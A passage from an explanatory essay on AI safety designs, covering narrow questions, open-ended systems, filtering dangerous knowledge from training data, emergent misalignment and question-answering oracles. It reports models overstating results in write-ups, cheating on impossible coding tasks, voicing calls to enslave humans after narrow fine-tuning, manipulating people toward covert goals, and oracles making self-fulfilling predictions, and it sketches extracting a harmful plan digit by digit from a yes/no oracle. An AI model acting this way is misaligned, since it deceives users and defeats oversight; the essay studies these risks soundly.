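which comes to about 1 in 5,810, the figure Infobae cites from Anthropic. The pattern is exactly what one would expect from lrand48, a standard function in the libraries of the C programming language, because its outputs never use the top bit. Valsorda's 2023 announcement had printed all four of these seeds, as extra targets for the phrase crackers that did not count toward the bounty.

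The five seeds in the bounty took more work, because the NSA's program kept only one byte of each output. Claude used lattice reduction, a method that can recover hidden whole numbers from partial information, to reconstruct the generator's internal state. It then ran the generator backward to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. The recovered times fall between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that started on August 16, 1997.

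Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by writing a separate version of the procedure. The Anthropic team received the full bounty, although there had never been a hashed sentence to find. The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the standards bodies published, and nobody has found out why. Infobae reports that the team also could not explain the seed of the curve B-163, or the origin of the base points (other values the curves need) for four of the five curves in the bounty.

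This answer served the purpose of the bounty better than a sentence would have. Valsorda wanted to calm fears that the NSA had chosen weak curves, but had acknowledged that even the right sentence would not be a complete guarantee. Someone could write endless sentences and keep whichever one gave the desired curve. Clock times leave much less choice. Suppose the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates from each. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, which gives about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. Two cryptographers had described a technique for exploiting the choice of seed, but it relied on 70 bits.

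The model looked beyond sentences, but not far beyond them. A standard generator started from the clock was an obvious choice for a programmer in 1997. With only 63 million possible starting times, anyone who thought of the idea could probably have tested it on an ordinary computer, so the main obstacle was the question people were asking.

The employee's wording contributed to the result. "How were these numbers generated?" can be answered with a clock, but "Which sentence did Solinas hash?" assumes that he hashed a sentence. Someone would have to give Claude the second question too to find out whether it would have challenged that premise. Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic, including Steve Weis, whose earlier article had collected what was known about the seeds. The question therefore left out the phrase theory even though someone on the team knew it very well.

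### When to doubt the question

A failed search is evidence about the question as well as about the answer. Suppose somebody starts out believing with probability q that the answer lies where the question points. They search a fraction c of that space, each part of which was equally likely to contain the answer, and find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is in that space falls to

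q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)].

For someone who was 90% sure of the premise, the probability falls to 82% after searching half of the space without success, 47% after nine-tenths, and 8% after 99%. A person who has searched nine-tenths of the space should therefore take the alternatives about as seriously as the original idea.

The hard part is estimating c. Unlike a list of 34 generators, the set of English sentences is endless, so people could always blame a failure on not having tried the right sentence yet. Solinas's own attempts were stronger evidence, since he was testing phrases close to the one he remembered. Even these were inconclusive, because changing a single character of the input changes the hash completely, so a correct guess with a missing period would have looked like any other failure. When nobody can tell how much of a space a search has covered, it's worth deciding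 in advance how much time or money to spend on the narrow question before asking a wider one.

### Systems that keep producing surprises

People can build a system that keeps generating things nobody listed, instead of widening one question at a time. Researchers call such a system open-ended. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define the term by what an observer can predict. The system produces a series of outputs, such as designs, programs or strategies. An observer who has seen the outputs up to time t predicts the output at a later time T, and ℓ(t, T) measures the error.

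The series is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later time T′ such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

where E denotes an average over chance. In other words, an observer who stops learning at time t will always meet something harder to predict later on. The series is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so seeing more of the series always improves the prediction. An open-ended system must satisfy both conditions.

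A television showing random static fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the second, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. According to Hughes and colleagues, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, meets both conditions. Its strategies surprised experts throughout its training, and people who studied its play did better against it.

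An open-ended system doesn't need a wide domain, since AlphaGo is about as narrow as the chess program described earlier. Hughes and colleagues argue that the rules of Go made the search manageable but also kept AlphaGo from discovering science that combines ideas from different fields. A narrow domain can also run out of surprises. In their example, a person reading Wikipedia's articles on elliptic-curve cryptography would exhaust the subject much sooner than someone reading the whole encyclopedia. They add that people still make discoveries in narrow fields through experiment and reasoning, as in the story of the seeds. Even a large domain has limits, since AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, stopped showing much that was new after about a month.

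Whether a system meets the definition depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be novel and learnable to an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from it and an alien expert might find nothing new in it. The observer's measure of error also determines which features of the designs matter. For someone commissioning a search, novelty and learnability together roughly describe a good surprise, which is hard to predict but makes sense afterward. Neither condition requires the outputs to be useful or safe, so a series of increasingly ingenious poisons could meet both.

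### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety research must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. One of their reasons is a three-way trade-off between speed (how quickly a system generates outputs), novelty (how original they are) and safety (whether the system respects its constraints and avoids harm). They say improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

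Their formal definitions do not establish this. They adopt the two conditions from Hughes and colleagues and add a measure of harm, h. The estimated risk of a future output A is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

where M_t is the observer's predictive model at time t. An output is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no more than a threshold ε. Safety certification fails if one output falls below the threshold but a later one exceeds it.

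That can happen, but novelty doesn't imply it, because an output can be both unpredictable and harmless. A program that kept proving stranger theorems about whole numbers could satisfy both conditions while h stayed near zero. Sheth and colleagues say that a similar condition, for a system that drifts away from human values, cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone. None of the definitions measures how quickly outputs appear, so they cannot imply a trade-off involving speed.

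The evidence for the three-way trade-off is also thin, consisting of one example. Sheth and colleagues point to OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its community registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 entries, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. These figures show rapid growth alongside poor security, but there is no version with slower growth or less original skills to compare, so they don't show that such a version would have been safer. The number of users also doesn't measure novelty.

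If a team has H hours a week for checking and each output takes r hours to check, it can check H/r outputs a week. Any others must wait or go out unchecked. Unusual outputs generally take longer to check, so more novelty means a larger r. With H fixed, the team can't keep increasing both speed and novelty without releasing some outputs unchecked.

But this trade-off depends on how hard a solution is to check. Valsorda could test a surprising explanation of the seeds by running a short program, whereas a surprising drug needs clinical trials. Sheth and colleagues also want developers to choose the balance openly and fit it to the application, allowing more freedom in art and games than in robotics or medicine. That advice is sensible even if the strong form of the trade-off is wrong.

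### Freedom to explore is not enough

A wide search may find nothing useful, or find something useful only after a great many attempts. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, needed about a million iterations to discover a useful new rule for packing items into bins.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent something valuable when the method was left open. Two models tried to devise an AI training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. They ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

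Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. Both already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished work. The agents completed all of the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results.

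One training method and two research questions are a small sample, and models are improving quickly. Agents have also done far better in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof, as with the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Agents inventing training methods get feedback only from slow, expensive experiments. This may explain part of the difference, but neither study isolates its effect. The inflated write-ups are a particular problem for people asking open questions, who know less in advance about what a good answer looks like.

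### Whether models challenge the question

People might hope to keep asking narrow questions and rely on the model to detect when something is missing. Several benchmarks from 2025 test parts of this ability.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models reasoning problems that each lacked one necessary fact and asked them to choose the question that would supply it from several options. The leading models did very well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem, so a model that can solve a problem may still fail to notice what information is missing.

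Other benchmarks use a simulated person. In *UserBench* (2025), the person is planning a trip and reveals preferences gradually and often indirectly. Even the most advanced models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. On average, the models' answers satisfied everything the person wanted only 20% of the time.

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) removed details from real bug reports and let agents question a simulated user who had the full version. The agents had trouble telling vague reports from complete ones. When they did ask questions, they performed up to 74% better on the vague reports than when they worked alone.

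All three benchmarks remove information that the model needs, but the question about the last three characters of a file name is complete and has a correct answer. A model could therefore do well on all three and still return "peg".

*Beyond Reactivity* (2025) comes closer to the XY problem, because nobody tells the agent what is wrong. The agent must search through a simulated user's information, identify a problem holding up the user's work, and choose a suitable response. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for the best overall score, 40%. Current models are considerably stronger, so this figure probably understates what they can do.

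Letting a model object can make a large difference, as it did when GPT-5 was allowed to flag ImpossibleBench's contradictory software tasks and stop. But those contradictions were deliberate and fairly easy to find, and a false premise like the hashed sentence is much harder for a model to notice.

### Asking a wider question

It helps to state the aim as well as the question. Someone might ask, "How do I get the last three characters of a file name? I want to know what type of file it is." The second sentence lets the helper correct the approach. A wider version of the seeds question might read: "We want to know how the NSA produced these numbers, so that people can judge whether anyone could have chosen them to create a weakness. One employee remembered hashing an English sentence, but nobody has confirmed this." The recollection is now evidence, and the answer doesn't have to agree with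 it.

Mentioning the recollection at all could still bias the search toward sentences. When an attempt takes few resources, people can ask the question twice, once with the favored theory and once without it, and compare the answers.

People should also ask which assumptions change the best available answer. The contractor's question assumes that the machine must be a bulldozer, that the materials must come from the yard and that the hillside must be removed. A contract might require removing the hillside, but using a bulldozer might only be a habit. The contractor can ask the system to list such assumptions and estimate how much dropping each one would help, then decide which are real limits.

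Economists have an exact version of this test for numerical limits. The shadow price of a limit is how much the best achievable result would improve if the limit were relaxed by one small unit. If the contractor has ten tons of steel and the best design uses eight, the shadow price of steel is zero and there is no point in asking for more. If the best design uses all ten, an eleventh ton might be worth a good deal. The calculation covers only limits that somebody has written down, so it can't show that the contractor needed an excavator.

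For that, the contractor has to ask for options outside the list. A good way to do this is to ask the system to answer the original question first, then describe a few approaches the question ruled out and what each would require. The contractor gets a usable bulldozer design either way. The other approaches are only suggestions, so even one as bad as the ambulance service's plan to decline distant calls does no harm unless somebody adopts it.

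A team that asks many narrow questions can estimate how often its wording excludes the answer. It could review its last 20 solved problems and count the solutions that lay outside the question as first written. If there were six, the estimate would be 30%. The true rate is probably higher, because a problem whose solution lies outside the question may stay unsolved and so never be counted.

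## Limiting what the system knows

Asking a wider question won't help if the system lacks the knowledge to answer it, and developers sometimes withhold knowledge on purpose. People can talk a system out of following an instruction to avoid a subject, but a model that never learned how to grow a dangerous virus can't explain it from memory, however cleverly they ask. Withholding that knowledge can also make the system less useful to a vaccine researcher, who may need it. And the protection depends on whether developers can separate knowledge of one domain from knowledge of the rest of the world.

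### Rich domains

Tic-tac-toe is easy to wall off because two players can fill its nine squares in at most 362,880 orders. In *Rich domain*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if it differs from tic-tac-toe in two ways. First, it has too many strategies, with too little pattern among them, for people to search through all the best ones. Second, people can't easily use what they know about its workings to prove that an event is impossible or a goal is out of reach. Richness is a matter of degree, and Yudkowsky defines it relative to human intelligence.

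His examples, from poorest to richest, are logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world. "Logical" means that nothing exists except the rules of the game. Logical Go has vastly more positions than tic-tac-toe, and nobody can survey all its strategies, but nothing can happen in it except stones appearing on a board and disappearing from it. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks higher because its players can do things outside the rules of the game, such as take a bribe.

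Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists things a player at a real chessboard could do besides playing well, such as choosing a move that exploits this opponent's weaknesses, switching pieces while nobody is looking, paying the referees, or tampering with the cameras so that the opponent appears to cheat. The argument is that most things in the world affect many other things, so a task that looks closed usually has solutions outside its apparent limits. Bird and Layzell's evolved radios support this, since a blind search with ten transistors found such a solution, which its designers had not considered.

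Not every connection is usable, however. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but presumably no AI system could use that pull to achieve anything. Whoever declares a domain closed is judging that none of its connections are usable, and the system may be better than they are at finding uses for them. Arbital suggests, as a rough figure, assigning a probability of at least one in three that a superintelligence is uncontainable, meaning that it may have strategies people can't foresee, unless its options are extremely simple. No calculation supports this figure, and it has little bearing on a route planner.

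The exception is a system that only proves theorems from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* describes a similar design. People give the system a theorem and it writes a proof. A simple checking program, whose exact code the system doesn't know, outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, then deletes the proof. People see only that digit. If the checker has no flaws, a 1 means that the theorem has a proof, whatever the system was trying to achieve. A 0 doesn't show that no proof exists, because the system may have failed to find one or withheld it. Most of the protection comes from limiting the output to one digit, and would remain even if the system had read the entire internet.

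### An oracle for the Navier–Stokes equations

Mathematics and physics are natural places to try a domain-limited oracle. *Thinking Inside the Box*, the 2012 paper that recommended narrow questions, argued that such an oracle would be safer than a general one if people could verify the restriction. Its example was an oracle for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The paper argued that fields involving people would require general ability. An oracle predicting the effects of a tax, for instance, would need information about wages, families, elections and much else.

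In September 2026 an AI system solved the most famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which is whether a fluid that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

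OpenAI gave separate groups different versions of the problem. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the company moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started.

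The model behind these agents was almost certainly general-purpose, although OpenAI's announcement never uses that term. The announcement describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which is general-purpose, and as performing unusually well on benchmarks "including mathematics". OpenAI's posts, which Code Newsletter reproduced, mention a large improvement on many benchmarks, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes the company calling it a "next-generation model". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the same model produced 722 manuscripts released that October, but these are weaker evidence of breadth because they cover mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI was more explicit about an earlier internal model, which disproved a geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős in May. The company called it a general-purpose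 reasoning model, according to Shein's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026).

So the solution did not come from anything like the oracle in the 2012 paper, but this doesn't prove that it required a general model. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, which combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that reaches infinite speed. Their version needed an irregular outside force, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth. A system trained only on mathematics could have read all of this work. It might have had more trouble with the rest of the effort, in which the agents wrote code and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI did not report running a mathematics-only system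 for comparison.

OpenAI's system also had broad knowledge, though its task was narrow. For safety, OpenAI isolated and monitored the agents instead of limiting what they knew, and a computer could check the finished proof.

### Too limited to matter

The solution is a major result in mathematics but has little practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote a few days before the announcement that such a result would not radically change how people model weather or climate.

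*Relevant limited AI* raises the more general worry that a system limited enough to be safe may be too limited to matter. Its standard for mattering is very high: the system must do something useful enough to prevent catastrophe. People may be able to contain the theorem prover that gives one-digit answers, but Arbital points out that nobody has stated a plan that could save the world using only a superhuman ability to detect which theorems are provable. Agreeing to build only theorem provers wouldn't help either, because humanity lacks the coordination to keep such an agreement indefinitely.

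Arbital leaves finding a task that meets this standard as an open problem. The task might have a goal that is exceptionally easy to specify, or a well-understood algorithm might be able to do it without improving itself. The system might also have too few options for its domain to be rich, but still have one that people couldn't have found otherwise.

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, are more hopeful about mathematics. They suggest that mathematical oracles could help prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly. A hospital, for example, might want a proof that the software in a radiotherapy machine can never exceed a set dose, and even a single trustworthy digit would be very useful. However, the theorem would cover only the conditions its author included, so a worn-out sensor could still cause an overdose.

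Most people who choose an AI system need it to do something much less demanding than prevent a catastrophe. AlphaTensor had no information about anything outside its game and still found new ways to multiply matrices. For a well-defined job like that one, leaving out all other information may make a system only slightly less useful.

### Training on one field

The most direct way to limit what a system knows is to train it on one field only. This works best when the field's rules can generate the training data, as they did for AlphaTensor. Developers can then check the restriction by reading the rules and the program that applies them.

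Most fields don't generate their own data, and text from any one field contains a lot about other fields. Medical journals, for example, discuss poverty, insurance and lawsuits. A developer who trains on text may therefore find it easier to build a broad model with one subject left out than to build a narrow model.

### Filtering out one subject

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on knowledge related to biological weapons. It focused mainly on models with published weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. Anyone can download these weights and train the model further, and a few hundred steps of this fine-tuning are usually enough to undo the safety measures that developers add to a finished model.

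The full filter has two stages. First, a program looks for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in, which covers about 92% of the main training data. A small classifier then scores the remaining documents and rejects any above a threshold. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

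O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the strictest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. If, say, one document in a thousand contained dangerous knowledge, about 99% of what this filter removed was harmless. Even so, they saw no decline on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

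To measure the unwanted knowledge, they used a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they excluded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

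The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the alternatives could withstand. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a harmful subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

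This kind of attack partly provides the verification that the 2012 paper required. If the knowledge had only been hidden, the attack would probably have recovered it quickly. But the test covers one subject, and a filtered model still has broad knowledge of others. Filtering does not protect against dangerous subjects that nobody thought to remove.

A determined attacker could also fine-tune a model further. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a longer run would be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the test and its accompanying documents reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce. They also did not train their models to follow instructions, and these models were weaker than other open models of similar size.

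Dropping a whole document because of a few sentences is wasteful, but keeping it may be risky because a model can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject while trying to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. In one version the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, and in the other a blank symbol replaces them.

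With the second version, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, became so poor at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. With document filtering, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests in biology and other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, though even the largest was very small compared with commercial models.

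In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model. This is evidence against the objection that a model may need to know about a subject to recognize and refuse requests about it. The objection seems stronger when the filter targets behavior rather than facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models less robust to attack. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a bad request without any particular knowledge.

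Someone still has to decide what the subject includes. The biology test has questions about how bird flu adapts to spread among mammals, which a laboratory watching for the next pandemic also needs to know. Filtering happens before anyone asks the system a question, so it can't keep this knowledge from a terrorist without also keeping it from the laboratory.

### Keeping out knowledge of people

Some researchers would leave out knowledge of people instead of pathogens. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that safety researchers should put more effort into systems that don't model human beings. One reason they gave is that once a system has learned what people approve of, their approval is no longer independent evidence that its work is good, because the system may have produced whatever would look good to them. A system that knows only about materials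 and loads can't tailor a bridge design to please its reviewers.

Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview of ways to build safe advanced AI includes a proposal of this kind, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on mathematics, science and engineering problems. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to make sure it wasn't reasoning about other subjects. Such a system might design better batteries, but it would be little use for teaching, management or other jobs that depend on understanding people.

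Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that knowledge of people is hard to keep out entirely. Even an engineering problem reveals something about whoever posed it. A request for a quieter, lighter hair dryer implies that the user has hair, can hear and has limited grip strength. Scientific papers reveal much more, since they contain names, acknowledgments and disputes with other researchers. Current language models are nearly the opposite of STEM AI because they are trained on an enormous range of human writing.

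The ignorance would also make specification gaps worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed filling those gaps using human laws and norms, which a system can't do if it doesn't know them. The system would be worse at manipulating the ambulance manager, but it would also have no reason to question a plan that abandons distant farmers.

### Training a narrow system with a general one

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to use a general system to generate training data for narrow ones. The general system would be non-agentic, meaning that it explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. For example, it could generate data about how certain proteins behave, and a narrow system would learn from it. This would help in fields with too little clean data.

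Some evidence suggests that a broad model can train a more limited one. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2025), who suppressed a capability in one model and then trained a new model from scratch on that model's outputs. The new model could match one that had learned only from harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that these models had at most 500 million parameters and underwent only 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. The method also requires someone to build the broad model first and trust it enough to use its outputs.

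### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

A system can also learn from what it reads after training. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage.

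How much this matters depends on where the passage comes from. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. This is reasonable for a single fact in a single abstract, but less convincing for information scattered across 50 technical papers, because a capable model might piece it together much better than the person could.

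A company that keeps its model on its own servers can benefit from this weakness. It could store sensitive material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The pandemic laboratory would then get its answer, and the company could withdraw access without retraining the model.

### Narrow training that changes behavior broadly

Companies often make a specialist model by fine-tuning a general one on examples from one field. This training can also change how the model behaves outside that field. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

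When they tried examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone can't explain it. A plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users, which is a much broader lesson than how to write bad code.

The effect also occurs with other subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two methods of adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty raised the honesty score above its original level, but lowered the rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

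The damage also varies between questions, so it is hard to rule out with a few test questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterward. A developer might use this to choose which questions to test. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, but found no convincing case in which the model learned the task equally well with less broad harm.

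All of these experiments trained a general model on deliberately bad examples. They don't show that ordinary specialist data is harmful, and they aren't evidence against AlphaTensor, which can't give financial advice or call for enslaving humans. But a bank that fine-tunes a general model on its loan files doesn't know that every file is a good example, so it should test the resulting model on questions unrelated to loans.

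### Narrow parts in a wide system

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that many narrow systems together could provide what people want from a general one. He called this arrangement comprehensive AI services. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services as people needed them. Each would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and none would need a long-term goal of its own.

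This would address much of the worry that safe systems are too limited to be useful, since the collection could be as broad as anyone liked. But breadth can bring back the risks the restrictions were meant to remove. For example, connecting a search service to one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would restore much of the information the filter removed. A person could also divide a harmful project among several services so that each received an ordinary-looking request.

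Sarma and Hay argue that flaws in a domain-limited oracle aren't inherently risky when people use it only in its own field, but may be dangerous inside a larger system with more general abilities. Their main example is computer algebra software, which manipulates formulas for mathematicians and engineers. Suppose such a program simplifies √(x²) to x, which is wrong whenever x is negative. A student might lose a mark, but a larger AI system that discovered the flaw could exploit it to give people a false answer that seemed to come from a trusted calculator and was hard to verify.

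Sarma and Hay want to integrate algebra programs with theorem provers, which accept only steps that follow from stated axioms. That would make the algebra programs more reliable, but it would not limit what the larger system does with correct answers. Drexler's arrangement at least lets people inspect what passes between the services. They would also need to test the services together, with the same search tools, shared notes and program for assigning work that customers will use.

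## Limiting the system to answering questions

Developers who want a system to know a great deal can still limit what it does with that knowledge. An oracle is a system that can only answer questions, so it can't move money or run a laboratory itself. But the people who read its answers can do these things, so an oracle still affects the world whenever somebody acts on an answer.

### How answers become actions

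People often act on what a chatbot tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the model's advice. The rate was still above 60% for the advice with the highest stakes. These figures are self-reported, and some of the compliance may reflect easy suggestions, since 60% of the hobby group also reported following advice. The personal advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

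*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses "oracle" in a narrower sense, for a model that people treat as an authority on personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, treating models this way became more common between 2023 and 2026. The study also looked at chat histories donated by 52 people, who tended to underestimate how often they had asked a model to judge or decide for them. Someone who doesn't notice that they are handing over a decision is unlikely to check the answer carefully.

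Answers can also push people toward a goal they don't know about. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as turning a person against a public policy, and compared its conversations with one-sided information cards. On policy questions, the conversations changed more minds than the cards. The model used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given the same goal but told not to deceive anyone. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on policy views, so a monitor that looks for manipulative language could miss much of a model's influence.

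The effect varied by subject. On food supplements, the model that wasn't explicitly told to manipulate people was less likely than the cards to strengthen a person's existing preference. These results don't show that an oracle would try to manipulate people on its own, because the experimenters supplied the goal and the measure of influence also includes honest persuasion.

A system that only answers questions might still use its answers to influence events because of how its developers score it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that predicts stock prices and is rewarded for accuracy. It could predict that a company's shares will be worthless within a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the system earns the full reward.

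Whether a real system has this incentive depends on its training. Everitt and colleagues point out that a system that learns from answers fixed in advance, such as labels on photographs, can't improve its score by changing the world, so it doesn't learn to try, and it keeps behaving this way after training. The incentive appears when the score depends on events that happen after people have read the answer.

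A prediction can also be self-fulfilling even when the system has nothing to gain. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same kind of choice five times, each time seeing an AI prediction and the outcome. The system never updated its predictions, but people adapted their behavior to them. This could make even an arbitrary prediction more accurate and make the AI seem more capable than it was.

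### Yes-or-no answers

The most restrictive answer format is yes or no. A series of n such answers can convey any one of 2ⁿ messages, so 10 answers can convey one of 1,024 and 20 can convey one of about a million.

This format limits what a single answer conveys, but a patient person can still extract a long text by asking many questions. Someone could ask the oracle about the best plan for robbing a certain bank, written as zeros and ones, starting with whether the first digit is a 1, then whether the second is, and so on. At eight digits per character, a page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 questions, which a script asking one per second would finish in under seven hours. The script can keep the answers referring to the same text by including the digits found so far in each new question. An operator could limit the number of questions or block those about digits, but someone could still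 narrow down a plan with more natural questions.

The format hinders an honest user with an ordinary problem much more than a determined one with a script, because the honest user can only test ideas they already have. The ambulance manager could ask whether route C is faster than route B, but wouldn't ask about a second station without having thought of one. A broader question might help, such as "Is there any plan, apart from changing the route, that would save more than six lives a year?" If the answer were yes, the manager would know to keep looking, and further questions might eventually lead to the second station. But the manager has to suspect that something is missing and then guess what kind of thing it is.

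Short answers can be as influential as long ones. If someone asks whether to leave their partner, "yes" gives them a verdict without any reasoning to examine. For such questions, Cheng and colleagues recommend answers that lay out several interpretations and competing considerations, which a one-word answer can't do.

### Resetting between questions

Operators can also reset the system after each answer, so that it remembers nothing from earlier questions, and score every answer separately. Otherwise, a system rewarded over many questions might earn more by giving a worse answer now to gain an advantage later. For example, it might encourage its users to ask easier questions or give it more computing power.

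Resetting also has the more ordinary benefit of removing a system's notes from its own earlier work. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated far more often on impossible programming tasks after loading such notes.

A system that forgets everything after each answer can't build on what it has already found. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem shared partial results for 88 hours, and such a system could do similar work only if somebody copied the earlier results into each new question. Many chat programs do this by sending the model the whole conversation with every message. The model then has a memory in practice, and any influence its earlier answers were meant to have can continue through the copied text.

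Resetting also does nothing about the stock prediction, since one answer is enough to bankrupt the company.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

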